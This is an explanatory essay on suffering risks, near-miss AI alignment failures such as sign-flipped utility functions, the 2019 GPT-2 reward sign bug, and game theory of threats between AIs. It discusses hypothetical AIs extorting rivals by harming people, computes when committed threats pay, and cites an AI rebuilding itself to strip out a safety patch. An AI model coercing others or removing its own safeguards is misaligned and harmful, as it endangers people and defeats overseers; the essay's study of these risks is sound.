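# Partial value alignment and vulnerability to threats between AI systems

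## Threats, suffering risks and partial alignment explained

Alignment is the agreement between an AI system's goals and those of people. Much of the worry about powerful AI is that a system indifferent to human beings will take control of the future. A smaller literature, much of it by researchers who want to prevent extreme suffering, covers systems that are nearly aligned. Such a system would share most human concerns, including the wish that people not suffer, so another agent could threaten to cause suffering to get something from it. If the system refused and the other agent carried out the threat, the result might be worse than anything an indifferent AI would have had reason to do. The argument draws on game theory, the philosophy of coercion and the study of worst-case futures.

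### Alignment, full and partial

Writers use the word "alignment" in more than one way. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* refers in one place to aligning AI with human intent and in another to aligning it with the values of its designers. These differ, since a system might do exactly what its user intends without itself valuing anything the user cares about. Alignment of values is the sense that matters for threats. A system's values here are how it ranks outcomes from better to worse and how much it will give up to get one outcome and avoid another, whether or not it feels anything.

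A threat can also target values that an AI has learned from humans. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines an AI that controls financial or economic resources and has learned human preferences by inference. Another AI that wants the resources might threaten to violate those preferences in the most effective way, such as by killing people.

An AI is partially aligned if its values match human values in most respects but not all. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss a closely related idea, which they take from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and call flawed realization. In a flawed realization, the AI gets human values mostly right, but with a flaw that drastically changes the outcome. Their example is Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper"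 dreams. An AI that learned its values from the historical record might give such views too much weight and rank them above avoiding pain.

Partial alignment is a broader concept than a near miss, because the mismatch in values may be disastrous or may hardly matter. A near miss is an almost successful attempt at alignment that turns out worse than a complete failure would have. Some near misses involve only the AI and its own flaw. Threats also require a second agent, which exploits the part of the AI's values that was aligned correctly. Even a fully aligned AI would be vulnerable to threats, since people who care about suffering can themselves be extorted.

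### Suffering risks

DiGiovanni uses David Althaus and Lukas Gloor's 2016 definition of a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the chance of an event that causes suffering "in cosmically significant amounts". Sotala and Gloor define it in terms of severe suffering "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". Both definitions set a high bar. DiGiovanni reports that the meat industry was killing about 70 billion land animals a year by 2020, but Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) does not count factory farming as an s-risk that has come true. To qualify, the suffering would have to exceed today's by several orders of magnitude.

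So most threats, even terrible ones, are too small in scale to create an s-risk. An AI that extorted a government by threatening a city, for example, would not create one by carrying out the threat. To cause suffering on that scale, a threatener would need enormous resources and probably the ability to create minds that suffer, so this literature often assumes very advanced AI and digital minds. DiGiovanni notes that whether digital minds could suffer at all is philosophically controversial.

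Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. An incidental s-risk is a side effect: some agent pursues a goal, the efficient way of reaching it involves a great deal of suffering, and the agent either does not care or will not pay for the alternative. Factory farming has this structure on a smaller scale. Baumann's futuristic example is an AI that runs vast numbers of simulated minds to study human psychology or to predict what other agents will do. Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. If animals on many planets lived with hunger, disease and predation as wild animals do on Earth, that would be one, though Baumann finds this kind less worrying because nobody has observed any alien life. (If humans carried wildlife to other planets, he would class the result as incidental.)

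In agential s-risks, an agent causes suffering on purpose. The obvious motives are sadism, hatred of an outgroup and the desire for revenge. Baumann adds threats to bring about worst-case outcomes, made in an escalating conflict to force the other side to yield. Threats differ from the other motives because the threatener wants something else, such as money, territory or compliance, and would usually be content if no one suffered. DiGiovanni likewise writes that AIs in conflict may create things the other side hates as a tactic, even if none of them values the harm for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor describe the extreme version, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort an opponent that disvalues suffering.

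Baumann presents his scenarios as informed guesses and warns that they may account for only a small fraction of the total risk. The agential causes of s-risks listed by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours include strategic interactions that leave the parties worse off in total. The organisation guesses that s-risks are much less likely than human extinction, but it also thinks that fewer than 50 people work on them explicitly, so the guess is weak and could be too high or too low.

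### Threats, offers and warnings

Anderson's *On the Immorality of Threatening* defines a threat as a communication in which one party expresses that it will act to harm another's interests. A threat can be unconditional ("I will hurt you"), but the relevant ones here are conditional ("unless you do X, I will do Y"). Extortion uses a conditional threat to get something from the target. A conditional threat can also be used for deterrence, when the threatener only wants the target to refrain from something.

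Offers and conditional threats have the same logical form, but they differ in whether they would make someone better or worse off than a point of comparison, which philosophers call the baseline. Kiener, in *Coercion*, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* uses the examples of a robber and a travel salesman. A passerby who keeps her valuables would normally come to no harm, so the robber is making a threat, because refusing him would leave her below that baseline. The salesman is making an offer, because a customer who declines to pay simply goes without a holiday, as he would have anyway.

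It is sometimes unclear what "normally" means. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay set the terms of the modern discussion, imagined a slave owner who beats his slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and most people feel that it is a threat. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers, while the philosopher Alan Wertheimer used the moral one. David Zimmerman instead asked what the recipient's situation would be if the proposer had not interfered. On this view, an employer who stops castaways from building boats and then offers them work for very low pay is coercing them, even though the pay leaves them better off than being destitute.

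Bargaining between AI systems would raise the same difficulty. Suppose one system has supplied another with electricity for years at a fixed price, and now says it will cut the supply unless the price doubles. This is a threat if continued supply is the baseline, but hard bargaining over a trade if each side is free to walk away. Baumann wants AI systems to respond in a special way only to threats, and he concedes that telling threats apart from mutually beneficial trade is "quite difficult".

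Warnings are easier to distinguish from threats. In Anderson's example, N plans to beat up M if M does a certain thing, and L, who has no part in the plan, tells M about it. L's warning may put great pressure on M, but it describes a situation that exists whether or not L speaks. A threatener creates the situation, even when bluffing, which is why Anderson thinks a false threat is often a more serious wrong than a false warning with the same content.

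A threat also has to be credible to the target, which is one of Nozick's conditions for coercion. Anderson lists what credibility usually requires: the threatener can do what it announces, the target has no easy way to dodge the threat, disable it or retaliate, and there is some reason to expect the threatener to hold back if the target complies. A powerful agent can easily meet the first condition. It is harder to establish that the threatener would still want to carry out the threat after the target refused, and a small numerical example shows why.

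### A threat game

Suppose a threatener demands something from a target. If the target hands it over, the threatener gains 4 units and the target loses 4. If the target refuses, the threatener can either carry out the threat, in which case it loses 1 unit and the target loses 100, or let the matter drop. The numbers are illustrative, chosen so that the demand is small compared with the threatened harm and the threatener loses only a little by carrying out the threat.

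| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat, or a refused threat that the threatener drops | 0 | 0 |
| The target concedes | +4 | −4 |
| The target refuses and the threatener executes | −1 | −100 |

If the target refuses, the threatener has a final choice between dropping the threat, for a payoff of 0, and carrying it out, for a payoff of −1. Carrying it out would not get the demand met, so a threatener that cares only about these payoffs drops the threat. A target that understands this refuses, and the threat achieves nothing.

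A threatener can change this calculation by making a commitment, a step that binds its later behaviour so that others can believe it will do what it announced. The textbook case is an army that burns the bridge behind it, so that it can't retreat and the enemy knows it will fight. Thomas Schelling, the economist who made commitment central to the theory of bargaining, held that a threat has no effect unless the threatener can rearrange or display its incentives to show that it would have reason to act, as The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes* recounts. In the game, a threatener that has visibly bound itself to carry out its threat leaves the target a choice between −4 and −100. Because the threatener can no longer back down, the target gives in, and the threatener gains 4 without harming anyone.

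That is the case of certainty on both sides. With uncertainty the game yields two thresholds, one for each player.

Take the threatener first, and let *p* be the chance that the target concedes. A threatener bound to execute gains 4 with probability *p* and loses 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so it expects

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1.

This is above zero when *p* is greater than 0.2. The committed threat pays on average even if nearly four targets in five refuse.

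Let *q* be the chance that the threatener carries out the threat if the target refuses. The target loses 4 for certain if it concedes and 100*q* on average if it refuses, so conceding is better when *q* is greater than 0.04. A target that is 95 per cent sure the threatener is bluffing still does better to concede, because *q* is then 0.05.

In general, if the demand is worth *g* to each side, carrying out the threat loses the threatener *c*, and the harm to the target is *h*, the thresholds are *c*/(*g* + *c*) for the threatener and *g*/*h* for the target. The first falls as *c* falls, and the second falls as *h* rises. If the target valued avoiding the threatened event at only 3 units instead of 100, the second threshold would rise above 1, and giving up 4 units would not be worthwhile however credible the threat. Which threats can influence a target therefore depends on what it cares about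 and how much.

Anderson's point about holding back after compliance also affects the calculation, because the 0.04 threshold applies only if a target who concedes is safe. If the threatener might still carry out the threat, with probability *r*, conceding has an expected loss of 4 + 100*r*, and the target should concede only if *q* exceeds *r* by more than 0.04. Targets therefore have little reason to concede to a threatener known for hurting those who comply.

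The game's largest simplification is that it models a single encounter. An agent that expects to make many threats may execute one so that its later threats are believed, if that reputation is worth more to it than the 1 unit it loses by executing. Similarly, a target may refuse in order to discourage future threateners.

### Why execution is the harmful case

A concession in this game moves 4 units from one side to the other and destroys nothing, whereas carrying out the threat destroys 101 units. Anderson remarks that kidnappers who have to carry out their threats have often failed in their own aims. On Nozick's analysis, a refused threat does not count as coercion, because coercion requires the target to give in. Refused threats are nevertheless the main concern for the study of suffering risks, because they are the ones that may be carried out.

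Gains and losses can be very unequal near the threatener's threshold. At a concession rate of 30 per cent, a committed threatener expects to gain half a unit per threat, while the target expects to lose 71.2 units, 70 of them from execution. A policy that is barely worth adopting for the threatener can therefore be catastrophic for the target, and these payoffs give the threatener no reason to care about that loss.

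A target that knows all this may still refuse, either because it misjudges the threatener's resolve or because it committed to never giving in before it learned that the threatener was also committed. Researchers have studied both, among other causes of conflict between rational agents.

Baumann points out that concessions also do harm, because extortion drains the target's resources and may make a malicious agent more powerful. He still treats the execution of threats as the part of the problem to solve first. His proposed remedy, a surrogate goal that draws threats away from what matters, addresses only that part.

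The 100 units measure how bad the target finds the event, which need not damage the target's own body or property. If the target is an AI that cares about human beings, the threatener can hurt the AI by hurting people who take no part in the bargaining.

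## From 2014: accidents with almost-correct values

An AI's concern for people could also lead to disaster without any threats, and writers on AI risk worried about this first. By May 2012 a draft called *The AI design space near the FAI [draft]* was circulating on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion. (FAI stands for "friendly AI", the usual term at the time for an AI that is good for humanity.) Its thesis is that nearly friendly AIs can be more dangerous than AIs whose makers never attempted friendliness. An indifferent AI would have no reason to do what the AIs in these two examples do. In one, an AI that truly loves mankind concludes that the species should be put down, and releases a virus that makes everyone blissful until they die. In the other, an AI cuts people's brains apart to satisfy each hemisphere's slightly different desires.

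One commenter restated the argument by saying that as AI designs approach friendliness, they become potentially much worse than an AI that simply kills everyone. Human error makes it all but certain that an attempt will end in either a random bad AI or a monstrous near-success, the commenter said, so it isn't obvious that working towards friendly AI helps mankind. Another commenter replied that people are not reliable enough to get that close to friendliness, and are far more likely to build an AI that just kills them. If so, near misses could be terrible but too rare to matter much, though nobody has a good estimate of how rare they would be.

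The draft's examples mostly end in death. Researchers concerned with suffering then took up the idea. David Althaus explained near misses in 2014, and Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, made them a separate class of bad outcome. In the case Gloor calls "miserable creatures", programmers try to specify human-like beings and the conditions that are good for them, but mistakenly specify conditions that are bad for them. The AI then fills as much of the universe as it can with these beings.

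Gloor also explains why this might be worse than an AI with goals unrelated to people. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips might run painful simulations or build workers that suffer, but only as a means, and any resources it uses on them can't be turned into paperclips. In the near miss, the beings that suffer are what the AI aims to make, so it has reason to make as many as possible.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

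Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to prevent suffering, developed the idea furthest, in an essay on his website, Reducing Suffering. He uses two invented cases and warns that both are too simple to be forecasts.

In SignFlip, an AI contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function *V*, which gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is. Its makers tell it to maximise *V*, but a sign error makes it maximise −*V* instead. The AI therefore searches for whatever humans would consider worst and fills every galaxy it can reach with it. Its exact knowledge of human values makes the result worse, because an AI with a cruder idea of them would miss the worst possible outcome. Tomasik adds that if campaigners had persuaded humanity to care about insects, the AI would torment insects too.

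Tomasik first imagines a cosmic ray causing the error by striking the computer's memory, but notes that error-correcting memory would deal with this. He finds human slips slightly more worrying, though independent teams could check each other's work. He recalls losing minus signs in college physics problems, and he cites the hacking of John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, called a fraudulent email asking Podesta to change his password "legitimate" when he meant to type "illegitimate". The typo did harm that neither a correct reply nor gibberish would have done.

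In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its notion of a happy mind is slightly off, so the minds it builds suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Tomasik expects far less suffering per mind than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to cause any, but the number of minds would still be astronomical.

Wider moral concern could increase the harm here too. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so by a crude count, the computing power needed to simulate one human could simulate 28 cows. Someone who gives a cow's experience more than 1/28 the weight of a human's would therefore see more suffering in a universe of misconfigured cows than in one of misconfigured humans.

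Different ethical theories are safer in the two cases. A negative utilitarian, who wants only to minimise suffering, would never ask for a universe full of minds and so would avoid MisconfiguredMinds. But in SignFlip, the same view gives the AI a precise description of suffering to maximise. A view on which only happiness counts would be safer there, since an AI that reversed it would merely prevent happiness.

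### The one-in-a-million calculation

Tomasik then asks whether opposition to suffering might do more harm than good, given the risk of a flip. He supposes that by default the reachable universe will contain about a millionth of the suffering it could contain. Call the greatest possible amount 1 unit. If nobody gives the AI an aversion to suffering, the expected amount is 0.000001. If its makers do specify the aversion, the best result is that the AI abolishes suffering completely, but with some probability *s* its sign flips and it produces the full unit. Expected suffering is then

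*s* × 1 + (1 − *s*) × 0 = *s*.

So the aversion makes things worse in expectation whenever *s* is greater than one in a million. The result depends on an asymmetry between wanting to maximise and wanting to minimise something that is now rare. Someone who wants to maximise paperclips, for example, loses little if an AI minimises them instead, because few exist now. Someone who wants to minimise a rare thing has little to gain if an AI does so, but an enormous amount to lose if the AI maximises it.

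The numbers in the calculation are all assumptions. To see how much they matter, let *d* be the default amount of suffering, *e* the fraction of it that a correctly working AI would remove, and *m* the amount that a flipped AI would produce. If *m* is much larger than *d*, specifying the aversion is harmful when *s* is greater than roughly *ed*/*m*.

| Default suffering (*d*) | Share removed if all goes well (*e*) | Suffering after a flip (*m*) | Flip probability above which specifying does harm |
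|---|---|---|---|
| One millionth | All | 1 | 1 in a million |
| One millionth | A tenth | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| One thousandth | All | 1 | 1 in a thousand |
| One millionth | All | One thousandth | 1 in a thousand |

The first row is Tomasik's case, and the others are variations on it. Changing *d* or *m* by a factor of a thousand changes the threshold by the same factor, and nobody can estimate either variable that closely. The calculation is good evidence that a small chance of reversal could matter, though it is very weak evidence about where the threshold lies.

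Its comparison also requires an alternative AI that would do no special harm if the sign of its values flipped. An AI given all human values except those about suffering might not qualify, because reversing people's wishes about health, freedom and friendship could make them suffer terribly. The flip also has to go unnoticed until nobody can correct the AI, so *s* is smaller than the chance that a programmer ever makes a sign error.

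Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful. He suspects that such concern is quite positive, at least among people who might research these questions, but he is less sure that anyone should try to write it explicitly into an AI.

### Near-miss risk and alignment research

If near misses come from attempts at alignment, more alignment research might produce more of them. Tomasik pictures the risk rising and then falling as research progresses, like the Laffer curve in economics, where tax revenue peaks at an intermediate tax rate. With no alignment research, an AI's goals would be unrelated to human values, and the risk of a near miss would be close to zero. With perfect research, the AI would be fully aligned and the risk would be zero.

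He had written in an earlier essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, that the risk may be highest when safety work is good enough to bring an AI's goals close to human values but not good enough to keep humans in control. Control matters because people who could still switch the AI off would do so when they saw the miserable minds.

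Another year of research could raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak the world is on, and Tomasik has no data to show which. The curve also doesn't justify a campaign against alignment research, because it leaves out every other source of suffering and every benefit of success. He thinks people worried about near misses should study how to avoid them rather than try to increase or decrease the total amount of alignment research. Gloor had similarly proposed in 2016 that the problems behind the worst near misses be solved first, so that later progress in safety could not lead to them.

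Tomasik also doubts that near misses are worse overall than the alternatives. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might have learned enough of human values to avoid creating minds in the worst agony, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximiser's values would stop it from simulating torture if the results were useful. An AI with a distorted idea of sentience might also create far fewer sentient beings than a fully aligned one.

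His earlier essay gives what he calls "made-up estimates" of suffering for two kinds of future. Before he considers near misses, the entries add up to −210 in arbitrary units for a typical rogue AI and −228.2 for an AI inspired by human values. The gap of 18.2 is smaller than most of the entries, so a modest change to any of several would reverse the order. He thinks SignFlip and more realistic cases like it could decide the comparison, because they might be bad enough to dominate even at very low probability.

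### A sign error at OpenAI

Programmers have made this mistake in a real system. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, report on work at OpenAI in which they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" style. Paid labellers saw four continuations of a passage and picked the best. From these choices the researchers built a reward model *r*, which scores any continuation *y* of a text *x*, and they then trained GPT-2 to maximise

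*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)].

Here *ρ* is the probability that the original model gives to the continuation, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives to it, and *β* sets the weight of the second term. That term, the KL penalty, stops the model from drifting too far from ordinary language. In a test without the penalty, the model learned to score well with strings such as "easily easily easily!"

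While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Presumably the two reversals cancelled out in the penalty term, because training still kept the model's language natural while pushing it towards negative sentiment. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even when its attitude was positive. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it started from was innocent.

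Ziegler and colleagues were asleep while this happened and found out only when training had finished. They call the result "maximally bad output" and suggest that labellers should have had something like Toyota's Andon cord, so that any of them could stop a training run that was going wrong. OpenAI's post for a wider audience, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), gives the same account.

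As in SignFlip, the error reversed the goal but left the model's competence intact, and the instruction about what to avoid most became, in effect, the target. The incident shows that such an error can happen in practice and that the people in charge can miss it for a whole training run. It is much weaker evidence of how likely the error is, because one anecdote gives no error rate, and the developers of an AI with real power might check its objective far more carefully than a research team checks an experiment. The model in this incident could also do nothing except write text.

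### Keeping the worst outcomes out of reach

Better checking would make sign errors rarer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, wanted to make them less harmful when they happen. His page *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), the source of Tomasik's cosmic-ray example, uses "hyperexistential" for any outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. His principle is that an AI's design should be far from any design that would lead to such an outcome. An AI that maximises the true *V* violates this principle, because one small change would make it maximise −*V*.

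He first considers a patch. Add a term *W* to the utility function, so that the AI regards a piece of paper with a certain meaningless string written on it as the worst thing that could possibly exist. If the sign flips, the AI covers the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than covering it with paperclips. (A surrogate goal is a similar device against threats.)

Yudkowsky thinks the patch would fail, because a capable AI would have reason to remove it. Nobody would have any reason to make the dreaded paper except that the AI's utility function singles it out, so the AI could best prevent the event by building a successor whose utility function left the paper out. He suggests that *W* might instead refer to something harmless that would happen now and then anyway, so that deleting the term would not prevent it. The designers would then have to weight *W* so that the AI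 spent only a little effort on prevention and did not neglect everything else.

He prefers to leave the dangerous information out. An early AI should carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators have approved. It should never contain a full representation of human values, especially not the parts that identify fates worse than death. If people train it with labelled examples, they should label death and anything worse than death the same way, as "bad". Reversing the sign of the resulting utility function would then not make the AI favour torture over extinction. In the GPT-2 case, the equivalent would have been for labellers to rate explicit text as no worse than gloomy text, so that the reversed training would not have especially favoured explicit text.

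Yudkowsky doesn't think designers could keep an AI as far from causing ordinary extinction as from causing something worse, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that would destroy it. A calculator that answers 34 is likewise close to one that answers −34, and engineers just try to prevent the error. Few goals would lead an AI to seek outcomes worse than extinction, so designers can stay well away from those outcomes.

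Under this remedy, the AI puts death and torture in the same category, so it has no reason to choose the lesser evil when it can't prevent both. It also lacks a full picture of human values, so it can't be trusted to build a good future by its own judgement, which is why Yudkowsky recommends the approach only for early systems. He admits that some simple error might still lead the AI to the true *V*. That seems harder to rule out for language models, which learn what people dread from the text they train on. Designers could hardly keep that knowledge out of the AI, so they would have to keep it from shaping the AI's goals.

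Most of these cases begin with a bug or a misunderstanding, and no one is trying to exploit the AI's values. Yudkowsky mentions in passing an exception, in which an AI has the correct *V* but can be extorted. The worst outcome under *V* is then also the most effective threat against the AI, even though the AI hasn't malfunctioned.

In Tomasik's closest example, some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free as an act of mercy, and this has become a business. Organisations order birds in bulk for release, and hunters wait nearby to catch and resell them. The hunters need not wish the birds any harm, but they have learned that people will pay to free them.

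## The argument that nearly human values attract threats

The bird hunters make money from other people's kindness without any wish to be cruel. The argument about AI threats has the same structure, with an AI in the place of the kind buyers. It has five premises:

1. A threatener picks something that the target wants to avoid, since no other threat would influence it.
2. A nearly aligned AI wants to avoid most of what humans want to avoid, including suffering.
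3. Other agents can learn this about it.
4. Some targets refuse, and some threateners then do what they threatened to do.
5. The harm that follows is real by human standards, because the AI shares the human aversion that the threatener exploited.

If all five premises are true, giving an AI concern for people gives its rivals a reason to threaten people, which they would not have if the AI were indifferent. Whether capable agents would refuse to give in to threats, and whether they would carry out threats they had made, is disputed in a separate literature. The other premises concern how an AI's values affect who gets hurt.

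### Who has made the argument

Yudkowsky's 2017 statement of the argument is the clearest. He describes an AI that has the correct human utility function *V* but can be extorted, and warns that this vulnerability could make the worst outcome under *V* more likely. Giving the AI the goal of learning human values, instead of the values themselves, would not help, because information sufficient to work out *V* is also sufficient to work out what is worst under *V*.

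Yudkowsky's AI has exactly human values, so he is describing a danger of full alignment. Baumann imagines an AI that infers human preferences. This comes closer to partial alignment, since such inferences are rarely exact, but he doesn't ask what difference the errors would make.

Other writers treat near misses and threats as separate dangers. DiGiovanni lists near misses and conflicts between AIs as two ways an AI might deliberately cause suffering. Sotala and Gloor also discuss flawed realizations separately from AIs that mistreat minds to blackmail others. The claim that partial alignment invites threats combines the two dangers, and it seems to have received much less scrutiny than either.

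*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on the conditions under which extortion works, makes a similar claim about moral advocacy. Extortionists would try to threaten whichever agent they judge most vulnerable. People who spread their values therefore make extortionists more likely to target those values instead of other people's. Aligning powerful AIs with human values would also spread those values, and to agents that have a lot to give an extortionist.

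### Expected harm to people

The expected harm to people from such threats is the product of four factors:

*t* × (1 − *p*) × *q* × *H*.

Here *t* is the chance that someone threatens people in order to influence the AI, and *p* is the chance that the AI concedes, so 1 − *p* is the chance that it refuses. As in the threat game, *q* is the chance that the threatener carries out a refused threat. *H* is the harm by human standards, and *h* is the harm as the target counts it. The two are equal if the AI is fully aligned, but otherwise may differ.

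Suppose *t* is 10 per cent, the AI refuses one threat in five, threateners carry out half of the refused threats, and the harm is 100 units. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 100, or 1 unit. The formula leaves out the resources the AI loses when it concedes, and it assumes that nobody hurts people after the AI complies.

The factors also affect one another. An AI that cares more about people is a more attractive target, so *t* rises, but it is also more willing to give in, so it refuses less often. If stronger concern tripled the chance of a threat to 30 per cent and cut refusals to one in twenty, expected harm would fall to 0.75 units. If it cut refusals only to one in ten, expected harm would rise to 1.5. So even if all the argument's premises are true, they don't establish whether more concern for people leads to more harm.

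*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives three conditions for extortion to work well. The threatener must stand to gain much more than it risks, the target must have much more to lose than to gain by refusing, and carrying out the threat must hurt the target much more than the threatener. In the threat game, the threatener can gain 4 units or lose 1 whatever the target values, but whether the game meets the other two conditions depends on the target's values. A target that refuses may save 4 units, but if the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 100 units and the threatener loses 1. The target is then 96 units worse off than if it had complied. If the target counted the harm as only 5 units, refusing could save it 4 and would risk losing only 1 more than complying.

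### Three AIs in the threat game

A paperclip maximiser can also be a target. A rival could threaten to destroy its factories. If the maximiser counted that loss as 100 units, it would concede whenever *q* was above 0.04, just as an aligned AI would to protect people. But if it refused and the rival carried out the threat, the direct loss would be paperclips. Threatening to torture people would get nothing from a paperclip maximiser, so a rival that understood the maximiser's values would have no reason to do it.

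A paperclip maximiser also has a limited amount to lose, because its worst possible outcome is a universe without paperclips, which is roughly what it would get if any other agent took control. Many people think that some outcomes are far worse than extinction, so an agent threatening an AI with human-like values can threaten it with much worse than the loss of everything it has.

A fully aligned AI gives harm to people the same weight that people do, so a threat against them has its full effect on the AI. It concedes when *q* is above 0.04, giving up 4 units that it could have used for people.

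A nearly aligned AI might do the same. If its values differ from human values only about music, for example, it counts suffering at the full 100 units and faces the same threats as the fully aligned AI.

| AI | What an informed threatener targets | Concedes when *q* is above | Direct harm to people from an executed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | Paperclips | 0.04 | None |
| Nearly aligned, full concern for suffering | People | 0.04 | 100 |
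| Fully aligned | People | 0.04 | 100 |

An AI's concern for people exposes it to threats, however closely the rest of its values match theirs. In this respect, partial alignment is no worse than full alignment. It can be worse only if the mismatch in values changes how the AI responds to threats, and the effect of that mismatch depends on how the values differ.

An AI that cared too much about some harm would give up too much to prevent it. If it counted a human loss of 100 as 1,000, it would concede whenever *q* was above 0.004, and it might hand over 500 units to prevent a harm that people would give up at most 100 to avoid. Nobody would suffer directly, but threateners would gain a lot of resources.

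A mismatch could even protect people. Suppose an AI had learned an aversion to something harmless, like the Victorian objection to "improper" dreams, and considered it worse than torture. Threateners might then threaten to cause the harmless event rather than to hurt people. Yudkowsky considers and rejects a patch based on the same idea, in which the AI dreads a piece of paper. The most worrying mismatch is probably one in which the AI cares about people, but too little.

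### Weak concern for people

The numbers are illustrative. In every row, humans lose 100 units if the threat is carried out. They lose 4 units if the AI concedes, because it manages resources for them. The AIs differ only in how much weight they give to the human loss.

| Human loss as the AI counts it | Concedes when *q* is above | Expected human loss from a threat, *q* = 0.5 | Expected human loss from a threat, *q* = 1 |
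|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Never | 50 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 50 | 4 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 4 | 4 |

An AI that counts the loss as 3 would let people suffer it rather than give up 4 units, even if the threat were certain to be carried out, and by its own values this is sensible. At *q* = 0.5, an AI that counts the loss as 5 also refuses, because it expects to lose 2.5 units by refusing and 4 by conceding. By human standards, this refusal saves 4 units but brings an expected loss of 50.

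A threatener that knew an AI's values precisely would not demand 4 units if the AI counted the loss as 3. It might demand 2, which the AI would give up if *q* were above two thirds. Weak concern is therefore dangerous mainly when the threatener overestimates it.

Suppose that a committed threatener meets many AIs and can't tell them apart. Thirty per cent count the human loss as 100 and concede, while the other 70 per cent count it as 3 and refuse. At this concession rate, as before, the threatener gains an average of half a unit per threat, so it threatens them all. The executed threats cause an average human loss of 70 units per threat made, all of it suffered by people whose AI cared too little to concede. If all the AIs cared this little, the threatener would lose a unit every time and have no reason to continue. If all of them cared fully, it would get what it demanded every time and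 never execute a threat, though a fully aligned AI might also refuse as a matter of policy.

This is the strongest argument that partial alignment can be worse than full alignment. Threatening people is profitable when some AIs care strongly about them, and an AI that cares only weakly attracts the same threats but refuses to give in. The argument assumes that both kinds of AI exist and that the threatener knows too little to tell them apart. Both assumptions seem plausible if many developers build AIs with varying success, but nobody has measured how strongly any AI would weigh human suffering in such a bargain.

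### When the threatener also cares about people

So far the threatener has been indifferent to human suffering and has lost only 1 unit by carrying out the threat. *Factors of extortion scenarios* raises the possibility that a threatener holds back because it shares some of the target's values, so carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener too.

In the threat game, this effect could be strong. An indifferent threatener gains on average from a committed threat if more than 20 per cent of targets concede. If the threatener counts the human loss as 5 units, it loses 6 in total when it carries out the threat, so more than 60 per cent must concede. If it counts the loss as 100, it loses 101 in total, and more than 96 per cent must concede.

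An AI gains nothing by threatening people if no AI cares about them, and such threats also look unattractive if every powerful AI does. They are most attractive when AIs that care about people coexist with capable rivals that don't. Aligning one more AI could therefore raise or lower the total risk, since it adds a possible target and removes a possible threatener.

Shared values also allow targets to retaliate together. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes another difficulty for a threatener who targets several agents with the same values at once. Each target has a reason to refuse in the hope that the others will give in, and if any of them refuses, the threatener may carry out the threat even though others complied. The essay tentatively suggests that this might discourage extortion.

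It could also make failed threats more common. If ten AIs each concede with probability 0.9, independently of one another, the chance that all ten concede is about 35 per cent. A threatener that acts unless all ten concede would therefore carry out its threat about two times in three.

### Sharing human values but not human judgement

An AI can value everything exactly as people do and still handle threats badly. Suppose a threatener would carry out its threat half the time, and the AI counts the resulting human loss as the full 100 units. If the AI wrongly puts the chance at 2 per cent, it expects to lose 2 units by refusing and 4 by conceding. It therefore refuses, and people's expected loss is 50 units. If it instead mistook bluffs for real threats, it would give up 4 units to every bluffer.

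In a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter treated threats as a different problem from failing to know what humans want. The target of a threat knows that the threatened outcome is bad, but not how to discourage threats without too many being carried out. Some people would rather give in, while others would accept terrible losses to avoid rewarding extortion. Two AIs that rank outcomes identically could differ in the same way.

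The other commenter replied that uncertainty about values is part of the problem, because it gives a threatener more to exploit. Under negative utilitarianism, a threat to torture many simulated people has enormous force. Under total utilitarianism, which adds up happiness and suffering, the target might refuse and use the resources it kept by refusing to create enough happy people to outweigh the harm. An agent unsure which view is right may have to take the threat seriously. The first commenter accepted this and agreed that an AI with full knowledge of human values could therefore prevent some significant risks that an AI merely trying to do what its user wants could not.

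Letting people decide how to answer threats would expose those decisions to human error. Wei Dai, who often writes on alignment, makes a related point in a comment on Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one to gain similar influence. Wei Dai objects that people make many mistakes in pursuing their own goals, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that understands the goals and pursues them directly, especially if unaligned AIs are ready to exploit human error.

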